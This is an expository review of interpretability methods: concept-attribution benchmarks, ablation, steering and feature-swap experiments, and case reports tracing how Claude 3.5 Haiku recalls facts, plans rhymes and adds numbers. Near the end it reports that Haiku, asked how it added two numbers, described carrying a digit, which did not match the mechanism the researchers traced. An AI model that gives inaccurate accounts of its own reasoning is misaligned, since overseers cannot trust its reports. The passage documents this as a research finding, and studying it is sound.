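Activation times gradient gives 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, which predicts that removing the idea would lower the rating by 1.2 stars. The matching edit deletes the lobster from the review, which gives a rating of three stars and an effect of −1. TCAV's directional derivative is 0.8 for both edits, so it can't predict both −2 and −1.

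Abraham and colleagues define a method's error as the average distance between its estimates and the observed effects. They use three distances. The first depends only on an effect's direction, the second only on its size, and the third on both. The estimate of −1.6 has the right direction, so the first distance is 0 and the other two are 0.4. An estimate of +2 would have the right size but the wrong direction. In the benchmark itself, an effect is a list of five changes, one for each possible rating.

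Changing the food from negative to positive raised the prediction of BERT, trained to predict the ratings, by an average of 1.90 stars, and the same edits raised people's ratings by 1.84. For service, the figures were 1.42 and 0.98, so BERT seems to give service more weight than people do.

### A simple baseline wins

Abraham and colleagues compared TCAV and several other concept methods with a baseline that uses no attribution. To estimate how the prediction would change if the lobster were terrible, the baseline finds a different review with bad food, nice decor and rude service, and subtracts the original prediction from the prediction for that review. If the classifier predicts 2.3 stars for the other review, the estimate is 2.3 − 4 = −1.7 stars.

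This baseline did best overall in explaining BERT. Only iterative nullspace projection matched it on direction. This method removes a concept from the hidden activity and reruns the rest of the network. TCAV and ConceptSHAP, which combines concept vectors with Shapley values, did worse than the baseline.

As Abraham and colleagues point out, the comparison isn't quite even. The baseline uses predicted labels for all four aspects and information about which change it has to estimate, while TCAV and ConceptSHAP have neither. Many readers would take a sensitivity score as a prediction of what happens when an idea changes, and the result shows that it predicts this poorly. It doesn't show that TCAV measures sensitivity incorrectly. The baseline, however, doesn't identify which activity inside BERT represents the food.

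### What else an edit changes

The observed effect is the effect of the food alone only if the edit changes nothing else. In *CEBaB*, 99% of the edits achieved their aim according to a majority of the labellers. But people often had to rewrite much of the text to make these edits, and a rewritten review may also be angrier, shorter or vaguer. Labels for four aspects wouldn't reveal such changes.

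Language models can now make the edits, which is cheaper but has the same problem. In *Beyond Attribution*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, rewrite sentences so that they contained some concepts from a list and not others. Depending on the dataset, 94.7% to 98.1% of the rewritten sentences passed an automatic check, which covers only the concepts on the list. For two of the four datasets, GPT-4o both drew up the list and did the checking.

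The choice of edit also matters. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses edited questions to check the explanations that language models give for their own answers. It estimates how much each concept in a question affects the answer and compares this with the effect that the explanation implies. Its edits to medical exam questions only remove concepts, but in a test of social bias, some edits replace one concept with another. Removing a person's gender from a question can affect the answer differently from switching it.

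### Edits that follow a causal model

In *LIBERTy*, the most recent benchmark of this kind, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) try to define exactly what should change. They object that human edits only approximate the true effect and that restaurant reviews are short and simple. They begin with a causal model, a set of rules for how each concept depends on others and on random noise. In their dataset of job applications, for example, gender influences education and work experience, which influence the applicant's quality. Their other two datasets are medical forum posts and interviews with nurses about the risk of violence at work. Each has at least eight concepts, compared with four in *CEBaB*.

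GPT-4o writes each text from values drawn for all the concepts, following a template and a description of the writer. For the edited version, one concept is changed, every concept that depends on it is recomputed, and GPT-4o writes the text again. The noise, the template and the writer stay the same, and GPT-4o runs without randomness. The texts are about 300 to 350 words long.

Toker and colleagues tested explanations of five models, including GPT-4o. Besides the error, they measured order-faithfulness, which is how often a method correctly predicts which of two changes has the larger effect on each possible output. Guessing would give about 0.5. These are average results for explanations of single texts:

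| Method | Error (lower is better) | Order-faithfulness (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching with a network trained on the same task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concepts, as in *CEBaB* | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Edits written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Removing the concept from hidden activity | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The last method's figures come only from the medical dataset and from models whose internals are open. Matching works like the baseline in *CEBaB*, but its best version looks for texts that a second network, trained to predict the same label, represents in a similar way. It did very well for DeBERTa (error 0.16), which was trained on these datasets, and much less well for GPT-4o (0.48), which was not. Its advantage may come partly from the second network having learned the same task as the model it helps to explain.

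Attribution was included only in the test of which concepts matter most across a whole dataset. For DeBERTa on the medical posts, the concepts with the largest true effects were sensitivity to light, facial pain and dizziness. The best of the matching methods found all three. ConceptSHAP found only dizziness and listed a blocked nose and weakness as the other two. Matching also did best on average across the datasets and models.

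Since *CEBaB*, comparing similar texts has remained the better way to predict the effect of changing an idea. Neither benchmark tested attribution graphs, CRAFT or integrated gradients for concept vectors, so we can't tell from these results how well those methods would do.

Edits written by language models did better than matching on *CEBaB* in earlier research, but worse on *LIBERTy*. Toker and colleagues think the earlier result arose because the models' edits were compared with human edits, which are similar. The two benchmarks also measure different effects. A person who edits only the gender in a job application would change the name and a few pronouns. In *LIBERTy*, the applicant's education and work experience may also change, because they depend on gender in the causal model. A classifier that uses only work experience would therefore show an effect of gender. That effect is correct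 for the causal model, but it doesn't establish that the classifier relies on gender itself.

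## Tests that intervene inside the network

Editing a job application can show that an idea affects a classifier's answer, but not which hidden activity carries the effect. To find that out, researchers must change the activity itself. Attribution suggests which units to change, and changing them tests whether they matter and whether their labels are accurate. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) grade claims about a feature on six levels, from its presence in the hidden activity to an explanation of the network's computation. In their view, a claim near the top of this scale needs an intervention and a measurement of how the behaviour changes.

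### What each intervention tests

Suppose an attribution graph for the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" has a group of features labeled "Texas". Ablating the group tests whether the answer "Austin" depends on it in this prompt. Steering tests what the features can cause, for example by amplifying them in a prompt about Oakland. Neither method strictly tests whether the features represent Texas, because almost any damage to the model makes "Austin" less likely, and amplifying features that merely promote place names might make it more likely.

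Swapping one idea for another is a stricter test than only suppressing one. The researcher suppresses the Texas features and activates the features from another prompt's graph that are named "California". If both names are right, the model should answer "Sacramento". Many kinds of damage stop a model from answering "Austin", but few make it name the capital of a specific other state. Interchange interventions are also swaps, but they copy activity from a real run, whereas swaps between graph features usually multiply the activity by a number the researcher chooses.

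Features of cross-layer transcoders are awkward to change because each one writes to several layers. Suppose a Texas feature adds 1 unit of activity in each of layers 5 to 8. To double it, a researcher adds another unit in each layer, 4 in total. But the model's MLPs in layers 6 to 8 also receive the extra activity from layer 5 and may add more of the same, so the real change can exceed 4. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this double counting with constrained patching. Within a chosen window of layers, they hold each MLP output at its original value plus the intended change. MLPs after the window run normally on the changed activity, so if the window extends to the last layer, no later MLP can respond to the change.

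All of these interventions need a matched control, which is the same intervention on other units. If the control has an equal effect, the experiment doesn't support the name given to the original units. The right control depends on the rival explanation. To test whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect, researchers can choose random units, equal in number and from the same layers. They can choose units with equally high attribution to test whether disturbing any important units would have the same effect.

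### Blinding a game-playing agent

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) is an early study that starts with attribution and ends with a measured change in behaviour. The network it studies plays CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels in which a character jumps past buzzsaws and moving enemies to reach a coin. The network has no memory and sees one small image at a time. It outputs a probability for each possible next action, and a value that estimates the chance of completing the level, discounted for delay.

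The researchers used integrated gradients, with a zero baseline, to attribute the value to activations in the third of five convolutional layers. They then separated the positive attributions from the negative ones and applied non-negative matrix factorisation to both sets rather than to the activations. They looked at the image patches where each resulting pattern was strongest and gave the patterns names such as "buzzsaw obstacle", "coin" and "enemy moving left".

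These patterns suggested explanations for particular mistakes. At one point the value dropped from 94% to 85% for a single step, apparently because the network had mistaken the crouching character for a buzzsaw. To test the names, Hilton and colleagues edited the weights so that the next layer could no longer read a chosen pattern. If the pattern is a direction v across the channels, the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

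removes the part of any activity that lies along v. For example, if v = (0.8, 0.6) and the activity is (2, 1), their dot product is 2.2. Subtracting 2.2 × v leaves (0.24, −0.32), which has no component along v. Multiplying the next layer's weights by P builds this ablation into the network permanently. In practice each pattern was almost entirely one channel, so the edit came close to setting that channel's outgoing weights to zero.

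They ran each network on 10,000 levels and recorded what the character had collided with when it failed:

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

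Each edit serves as a control for the other. Both remove one pattern from the same layer, but one leads to collisions with buzzsaws and the other to collisions with enemies. General damage to the network would not produce that difference. Hilton and colleagues report no measurable effect on the agent's other abilities, although the second edit raised collisions with enemies moving right about eightfold. They note that enemies can change direction, which may explain the increase.

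The last row of the table shows how often the agent fails when the game, rather than the network, is changed so that the agent can't see buzzsaws at all. The edit to the network raised the failure rate only about 39% of the way to that level. Further editing raised it about 50% of the way before affecting other abilities, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws. The experiment confirms that the pattern matters, but the edit's effect understates how much the agent relies on seeing buzzsaws.

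In one image, the attributions counted the buzzsaw pattern in favour of success at one position and against it at the neighbouring one. Hilton and colleagues suspect that correlations in the game cause this. For instance, coins and long walls appear together at the end of a level. If the value should rise by 2% there, the network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both solutions work equally well on ordinary levels, but removing the coin pattern would lower the value by 1% in the first case and 3% in the second.

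Not every network has patterns that people can name. When the researchers trained the agent on only 100 levels, two of them judged on average about 20% of its features to be interpretable, compared with 84% when they trained it on 100,000 levels. They call these ratings subjective and mainly illustrative.

### Removing gender from a classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) removed features from a classifier to improve it, whereas the edits to the CoinRun agent could only make it worse. The classifier's task was to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but in the training data all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so it could get every training example right by using gender alone.

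Marks and colleagues' method, SHIFT, splits a language model's activity into sparse-autoencoder features. It then estimates the effect of ablating each feature as activation times gradient with the sign reversed. This estimate was accurate for most features but too low in the earliest parts of the network, so they used a version based on integrated gradients. A person then inspects the features with the largest estimated effects, decides which are irrelevant to the profession, and sets those to zero. The method doesn't require biographies of male nurses or female professors.

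They tested the classifier on biographies in which gender and profession were unrelated, to see what it now relied on. In the table, the gender column gives the percentage of answers that match the person's gender, so 50% means gender no longer helps predict the answer. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among four groups: male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

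| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing, an earlier method | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Removing neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Removing features chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
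| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The table has no row for removing random features, but the results partly make up for its absence. Random damage would push both profession and gender accuracy towards 50%. Instead, profession accuracy rose by 27 points while gender accuracy fell by 33, which is hard to explain unless the removed features carried gender information that the classifier had been using.

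For the retraining row, Marks and colleagues removed the features and then retrained the classifier on the biased data, where gender still predicted every label. The new classifier would probably have used any gender information that was easy to read, but its answers matched gender only 52.0% of the time, which suggests that little of that information remained.

Other researchers have reused the task. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports that SHIFT reduced the classifier's dependence on gender when a ranking replaced the person's judgement, and that removing the features brought the largest improvement. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) claims that its method needs fewer features and much less running time than SHIFT. The person's judgement may still be useful, because in the table, features chosen by a person gave better worst-group accuracy than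 features chosen with balanced data.

SHIFT doesn't need a small, readable circuit, because removing an idea only requires finding the features that carry it. A full explanation also has to include everything else that contributes. Marks and colleagues found that fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the small model Pythia-70M's preference for the right verb in subject-verb agreement, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. (Arora and colleagues have since disputed comparisons of this kind.) But the circuit that Marks and colleagues annotated for one sentence type had 86 nodes and reproduced only 21% of the preference.

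### Probe prompting

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, a revision of a 2025 paper, Birardi and Paulo (2026) test whether named groups of features can be used to exchange one entity for another. Their method groups features by how they respond to a few specially written prompts, whereas ADAG groups units by their attributions and Patel and colleagues' pipeline uses descriptions.

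The pipeline uses Gemma-2-2B and a cross-layer transcoder with about 2.5 million features. For the Dallas question, a language model writes probes such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin", and the pipeline records where each feature is most active in each probe. In the original prompt, one feature in layer 20 is most active on "is", so it might just detect that word. Across the probes, it is active on "is", "the" and "as", but always just before "capital", so the pipeline names it "Say (capital)".

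Fixed rules assign the roles. The pipeline goes through them in this order and stops at the first that fits:

| Role | Rule | Example of a name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dictionary | One peak token, the same in at least 80% of probes | Texas |
| Say X | Layer 7 or later, with peaks on function words such as "is" in at least 90% of active probes and clearly weaker activity on content words | Say (Austin) |
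| Relationship | Activity spread over the probe, with a median sparsity score below 0.45 | (capital) related |
| Concept | Layers up to 3, or peaks mostly on content words | Dallas |

The pipeline groups features with the same role and name into a supernode and leaves out any feature that fits none of the rules. Birardi and Paulo adjusted the thresholds on trial graphs before the main experiment. Changing any of four main thresholds by 10% altered the roles of at most 1.5% of features. In the Dallas graph, the rules placed 458 of 1,182 features in eight groups.

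For each swap, the researchers suppress the source entity's features with a multiplier of −2 and amplify the target entity's features with a multiplier of 20, leaving attention free to change. A swap succeeds if a text check finds the target answer in what the model writes next. The check is lenient and accepts a partial name or an answer that comes several words late.

The questions come from four domains:

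- the capital of the state that contains a city (2,450 ordered pairs of states)
- the author of the book in which a character appears (90 pairs)
- the founder of the company that makes a product (132 pairs)
- the first name of the artist who painted a picture (90 pairs)

Birardi and Paulo use two controls. For the random control, they draw features from outside the named groups, matching the number of features those groups have in each layer, and they try three such sets for each pair. For the influence-matched control, they take the most influential features in each graph until their total influence equals that of the features in the named groups.

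Each question has three fields: what the prompt mentions, the intermediate step, and the answer. For the US states, these are the city, the state and the capital. The researchers swapped all three by default, but they also tried each field alone and each pair, making seven combinations in total. When a swap failed, they tried other strengths, using amplifications of 0.1, 0.25, 0.6, 1.5, 4, 10 and 20 and stopping at the first success. If all of these failed, they made six more attempts in the range where the output was changing fastest.

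| Domain | Default settings | Best of seven combinations | Best combination and strength | Random control | Influence-matched control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US states | 31.4% | 69.8% | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | 6.7% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Products | 23.5% | 41.7% | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | 4.4% | 13.3% | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The 72.8% is the share of state pairs for which at least one setting worked. Someone who had to choose the settings in advance would succeed less often. Both controls included the search over strengths, but neither included the seven combinations, so the named groups had more chances to succeed.

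The comparison is fairer when the choice of features to swap and the strength of the swap are fixed. Swapping only the state and the capital at the default strength succeeded for 43.6% of state pairs. Swapping the book and the author succeeded for 66.7% of book pairs, and swapping the company and the founder succeeded for 34.1% of product pairs. These rates are still far above both controls, so the search can't account for most of the advantage. Adding the city to the state and the capital lowered success to about 31%, perhaps because the city features mostly represent what the prompt mentions rather than the answer.

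The search also strongly affects the influence control. In a separate test, Dallas was always the target and the other 49 states were the sources. Birardi and Paulo gave the influence-ranked features the pipeline's field labels and let the control use the seven combinations. With 21, 100 and 200 features, the control succeeded for 63%, 69% and 82% of the states. Without the labels, the rates were 6%, 12% and 2%. The pipeline's own groups succeeded for 82%, and groups made by a person for 78%.

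This could mean that the labels pick out the right features, or just that seven attempts are better than one. As a further control, the researchers shuffled the names of the features in the human-made groups and kept both searches. None of the 49 swaps succeeded. This suggests that the names matter, but the shuffled groups were small, so extra attempts could still help with larger groups.

Birardi and Paulo report two success rates for the random control that can't both follow the same scoring rule. Single random sets succeeded for 4.6% of state pairs at the default strength, but the best of three sets succeeded for only 0.7%, even with a search over strengths. If 4.6% is right, the best of three sets could reach about 14% at the default strength, still far below 43.6%.

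The evidence for paintings is weak. The influence-matched control covered only 56 of the 90 pairs. On those pairs, the named groups succeeded 16.1% of the time and the control 7.1%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.23). First names such as "Pablo" and "Claude" have many associations besides painting, which may make it hard for features to point to the right artist.

The random control also shows why losing the old answer is poor evidence that a group is named correctly. At the default settings, the old answer disappeared in 92.8% of state swaps with the named groups and in 83.4% with random features. In the other three domains, random features removed the old answer more often than the named groups did, but they didn't produce the new one.

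In some failed swaps, the name given to a group of features seems to have been nearly right. In a swap from Vermont to Kansas, the model gave Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of the capital, Topeka. In a swap from Windows to Oculus, it gave "Rift", an Oculus product, instead of the founder's name. The features in these groups carry information about Kansas and Oculus, but apparently not the information the question required.

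### Editing a fact and comparing graphs

Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, start with an intervention and use it to find the features. They change one fact in Gemma-2-2B, for example so that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. To do this, they use MEMIT, an existing technique, to alter MLP weights in layers 3 to 10. They then compute attribution graphs before and after the edit, using the same prompt and transcoder. Features active only before the edit are candidates for the old answer, and features active only afterwards are candidates for the new one.

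They rank the candidates with

score = |δ| × |ΔI|

where δ is the change in a feature's activation divided by the larger of its two activations, and ΔI is the change in its influence on the answer. A feature that goes from 0 to 4 has δ = 1, while one that goes from 4 to 5 has δ = 0.2.

A single edit changes much of the graph. Across 500 edits, 94% of the nodes in the new graph counted as newly active, and 27% of the nodes in the old graph counted as gone. Friedman and Song therefore also measured how much features changed on prompts about other facts, which the edit should not have affected. When they kept only features whose change was larger than 99% of the changes on those prompts, the two shares fell to 14.0% and 3.2%.

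In the Eiffel Tower example, the features look plausible. The ones that disappeared include features for the Louvre and the French Revolution, and the new ones include features for Caesar, Romulus and Remus, and rival popes in Rome and Avignon. But one highly ranked new feature also appeared in about half of the 25 edits the researchers compared, most of which had nothing to do with Rome. It was active in the layers that MEMIT alters, so it probably reflects the editing technique rather than the fact.

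Friedman and Song tested the features in the unedited model, using constrained patching to amplify the new features or suppress the old ones, all at once, in 24 edits. For comparison, they did the same with the same number of features from a ranking of the whole graph by influence. The results below are for the top 5% of candidates and are in centred logits (the answer's logit minus the average logit of all tokens).

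| Features | Change in the new answer | Change in the old answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Circuit-Diff, no filter | +9.98 | −42.4 |
| Influence ranking, same number | +5.90 | −41.3 |
| Circuit-Diff, after the filter | +8.16 | −24.8 |
| Influence ranking, same number | +4.94 | −35.3 |

Circuit-Diff is better at finding features that produce the new answer. For suppressing the old one, it does about as well as the influence ranking without the filter and worse with it. Both do better than random features and features ranked by activation. Each set's result is its best across the strengths and windows tried.

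The column for the old answer is more relevant to reliance, because it concerns the features behind the unedited model's normal answer. The method adds little in that column. The column for the new answer shows that the selected features can carry "Rome" to the output in a model that would normally answer "Paris". Friedman and Song chose these features because the edit had changed them, so it isn't surprising that the features can reproduce part of the edit's effect.

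The edit also makes the graph less trustworthy. The replacement score measures how much influence can be traced back to the prompt through features. On prompts about the edited fact, it fell by a median of about 0.3, while the completeness score fell by only about 0.06. Neither changed much on prompts about other facts. More of the influence on the new answer therefore passes through error nodes, and briefly retraining the transcoder on the edited model did not fix this. Single features rarely had much effect, so the evidence comes from large groups of features.

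### Activity outside the normal range

An intervention shows how the network behaves after we change it. To infer what the unchanged network relies on, we need reasons to think that the changed network still works in the usual way.

One reason to doubt an intervention's result is the intervention's strength. A multiplier of 20 can produce activity that no ordinary text would cause, and later layers may respond in ways they otherwise never do. Negative multipliers raise the same problem, because a transcoder feature's activation is never below zero. At a strength of 20, Birardi and Paulo's swaps towards Oklahoma often produced output that began with "AddTagHelper", a piece of computer code. Lowering the strength to 5 fixed 37 of 42 such swaps.

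The best control is to keep the activity within the range observed on ordinary inputs, such as by copying it from a real run. If that isn't possible, researchers can report the effect at every strength instead of only the best one. Of the successful swaps between named groups in the search, 47% used strengths near 2.4 and 40% used strengths near 6.9, which is more reassuring than the default of 20. Strengths of 50, 100 and 200 produced no new successes in 80 near misses, so the swaps don't work just because the intervention is strong.

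Measuring how much else a swap changes also helps. Birardi and Paulo used a standard measure called KL divergence to compare the probabilities of all possible next tokens before and after swaps. In 30 tests on US states, no swap succeeded when the divergence was 12 or more. A high divergence suggests that the model isn't working normally, though a low one doesn't prove that it is.

Ablation has a milder version of this problem. Most sparse features are zero on most inputs, so setting one to zero is a fairly ordinary change. For neurons and other units that are rarely zero, the unit's average value is usually closer than zero to what later layers normally receive. Marks and colleagues used averages in their tests on verbs, computed separately for each position in the sentence. Setting hundreds of units to their averages at once can still produce a combination of values that never otherwise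 occurs.

### Compensation by other components

Ablation can also miss features that a network relies on. If two detectors find the same buzzsaw, removing one may change little, like removing one input to max(a, b). Other components may also become more active once a detector is gone. Either could explain why the blinded CoinRun agent still avoided so many buzzsaws, and the failure rates don't show which did.

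Making the buzzsaws invisible, as Hilton and colleagues did, is a good control for the edit because it removes the idea from the input. The gap between 12.76% and 32.20% is the part of the effect that the edit missed. An idea such as "Texas" in a question about Dallas may have no equivalent control, because the word "Texas" isn't in the prompt.

A second option is to remove the suspected backups together with the first unit, and compare the result with removing the same number of other units. If the joint effect is much larger than the sum of the separate effects, the units were compensating for each other's removal. Researchers can also repeat an ablation while holding the later components at their original values, as constrained patching allows within its window. If the effect is large when these components are held fixed but small when they can change, this suggests that they compensate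 for the ablation.

These controls matter most when an ablation has no effect. In ADAG's test on the Dallas question, the answer hardly changed for most of the 64 groups when each was removed on its own. Some of those groups may be irrelevant, while others may have had backups, and single ablations can't distinguish the two.

### Steering through an unused route

Steering has the opposite weakness, since it can suggest reliance where there is none. The steered activity may reach the output by a route that the network doesn't use on ordinary inputs, as with the constructed feature that seemed to make verbs depend on gender. A matched control doesn't rule this out, because random features would fail to produce the new answer even if the named features produced it by such a route.

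Ablation on ordinary inputs helps check whether the network relies on an idea. If adding the idea changes the answer but removing it does not, and the controls for compensation find no backups, the network probably doesn't rely on that activity. SHIFT is less prone to this problem because it only removes features from the activity that the biographies produce. Circuit-Diff is more prone to it because MEMIT writes the new fact into particular layers, and the path from there to "Rome" may differ from the one the model uses for facts it learned in training.

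Researchers can also check whether the later steps happen as expected. Amplifying "Say (Austin)" features is a weak test of reasoning through Texas, because those features promote the answer directly. Birardi and Paulo's swaps of the intermediate step alone are more informative, because they didn't amplify the features grouped under the answer. Swapping the state features produced the new capital for 24.1% of pairs, and swapping the book features produced the new author for 63.3%.

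Even a state feature might write the capital's name directly to the output. Constrained patching can test this if the window extends to the last layer, so that later MLPs can't respond to the change. If the new capital still appears, the feature can promote it without a response from those MLPs. If it appears only when the later MLPs can respond, their response must contribute to the answer, as it would if the model looked up the capital from the state.

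## Case reports from large language models

A case report traces how one model produced its output on one prompt or a few similar ones. Interventions can confirm that the mechanism occurs on those prompts. Case reports don't show how often it occurs elsewhere, because researchers tend to publish the traces they managed to understand.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) collects such reports on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. Lindsey's team used the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, who belong to the same group. The team estimates that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and the published cases come from these successes.

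This selection limits what we can learn from the collection about frequency. Suppose the researchers had tried 100 prompts, understood 25, and found unspoken intermediate steps in 20 of those. The share of all 100 prompts with such steps could be anywhere from 20% to 95%, since the other 75 might all have them or all lack them. Lindsey and colleagues call their cases existence proofs and a biased sample. As a useful precaution, they named and grouped the features before measuring what any intervention did.

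### Two-step recall

When Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", it might first work out the state, or it might have memorised the answer. In the attribution graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, and both branches lead to "say Austin". The "Dallas" features also support "Austin" directly, so the graph contains a direct path as well as the two-step one.

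Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but largely spared "Texas". General damage to the model would probably have weakened both. However, some of the agreement with the graph is automatic, because constrained patching fixes activity in the earlier layers and so forces features there to change as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the answer.

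They also computed a graph for the same question about Oakland. They then replaced the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt with the "California" features from the Oakland graph, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". Swapping in places that aren't US states took stronger interventions.

This finding has held up in other models. Arora and colleagues found the same steps in Llama 3.1 8B, and Patel and colleagues found the intermediate step in Gemma-2-2B. In Gemma-2-2B, Birardi and Paulo's swaps of states also did far better than matched controls.

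### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the graph, important support for "rabbit" came from the line break before the second line. There, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected the model to choose "rabbit" only when it reached the end of the line.

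When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They also suppressed both candidates and activated a "green" feature from another poem, at each position in the text in turn. Only the intervention at the line break affected the last word. This controls well for position because the features and the type of intervention stayed the same.

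The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features contributed to the choice of "like", and suppressing them made Haiku write a word that led towards "habit" instead. In a random sample of 25 other poems, the researchers activated "rabbit" or "green" features at the planning position, and Haiku ended its line with the corresponding word 70% of the time. Some of these lines didn't rhyme. After a first line ending in "light", for example, Haiku wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." Another poem, with the "rabbit" features active, ended in "a timid hare", so the features seem to represent the word's meaning as well as the word itself.

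The 70% figure measures what the features can cause, not how often Haiku plans. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the transcoder may have lacked the right features, or Haiku may not have planned.

### The planning claim in later work

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned the idea of planning into a test. They count a model as planning for a later word if it has a feature that meets two conditions:

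- The later word is among the tokens that the feature promotes most.
- Suppressing the feature before the model writes its next token changes that token, changes at least one of the tokens between it and the later word, and removes the later word from the output.

Under this definition, choosing a rhyme early does not count as planning if the choice leaves the rest of the line unchanged.

Nainani and colleagues used sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B. Testing every feature at every position would have taken about 4 million interventions per prompt, so they first selected 20,000 to 30,000 features and positions that together accounted for at least 60% of the next token's prediction. They then suppressed features with the same target word as a group.

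On the carrot prompt, the version of Gemma trained to follow instructions wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." None of the model's features met both conditions. The researchers also inspected the circuit for "habit" by hand and found features for sounds and for compulsion, as in "had to grab". Features that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the last position. The researchers concluded that Gemma improvised the rhyme.

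The Gemma-2-2B result narrows the claim about planning but doesn't contradict the result for Haiku. Gemma-2-2B is a different, rather small model, and the researchers used a different kind of feature. Lindsey and colleagues also failed to find planned words in about half of Haiku's poems, so one Gemma poem without them is weak evidence about Gemma's poems in general.

Nainani and colleagues did find planning, by their definition, in some of 60 short programming tasks that the same model solves. In one, the model must sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. The correct code contains a comma and, a few tokens later, the number 1. Suppressing features that promote "1" made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, so it never specified how to sort. On similar tasks, and even on neighbouring tokens of the same task, the model sometimes planned and sometimes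 improvised. The base version of Gemma, without the instruction training, solved the improvised tasks reliably but did worse on those that involved planning.

I find the programming cases less convincing than Haiku's couplet. Anything that closes the bracket early removes the "1", and the definition doesn't require suppressing unrelated features for comparison. In Haiku, the new line ended in the other planned word, which is a more specific effect than losing the original ending.

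*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for implicit planning and applies them to rhymes and question answering, with steering experiments on both. Metrics can measure how much planning occurs across many prompts, which neither the couplet nor the sorting task can show.

### Adding two numbers

Haiku's graph for adding 36 and 59 shows two parallel paths. One works out the last digit, using features that respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The other estimates the size of the sum, using a feature for totals near 92. Together they give 95. People usually learn a different method, in which they add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1.

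Ameisen and colleagues, who first described this graph, explain why it needs the intermediate features for pairs of digits. A feature adds up its inputs before applying its threshold, so its total for two numbers x and y has the form

p(x, y) = u(x) + v(y) + constant

It follows that

p(1, 4) + p(2, 3) = p(1, 3) + p(2, 4)

A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. If each number contributes separately to the feature's input, the inputs for these two sums have the same combined total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. At least one of the latter would then also be above the feature's threshold, so the feature would also be active for a sum of 4 or 6. The model therefore can't compute the sum in one such step and needs an intermediate step.

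Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 weakened the whole last-digit path but left the estimate mostly intact, and Haiku output 98. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91. The experiment supports the separation of the two paths better than it supports any exact rule for the last digit. For example, adding the remaining digit to itself would explain the 8 in 98, since 9 + 9 = 18, but the same rule predicts 92 in the second case, not 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against such explanations.

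A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature helps Haiku predict the year 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with a feature for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence for the label, because the feature had the predicted effect in a very different context.

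Even so, the group had mislabelled some of these features at first. They had looked only at text examples and thought that a feature for 6 + 9 was a feature for sums ending in 5. They could correct this by testing all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, but an idea such as "harmful request" has no complete list of cases to test.

When asked how it got 95, Haiku described carrying the 1. The graph for this conversation contained the same features as before, so Haiku's explanation did not describe the method the researchers had traced. Other researchers had trouble finding a variable for the carried 1 in Llama and Gemma, which would make sense if those models also add without such a variable.

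### The blind spots in these cases

Fixed attention patterns, error nodes and missing inactive features affect this collection as they do any attribution graph. For example, when Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in three languages, features for opposites helped produce "large" mainly by changing where the model attended. The graph can't show this step because it treats attention patterns as fixed.

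Features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and features became more specialised as the transcoder grew. This makes it hard to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism, because different features may play the same role on different prompts.

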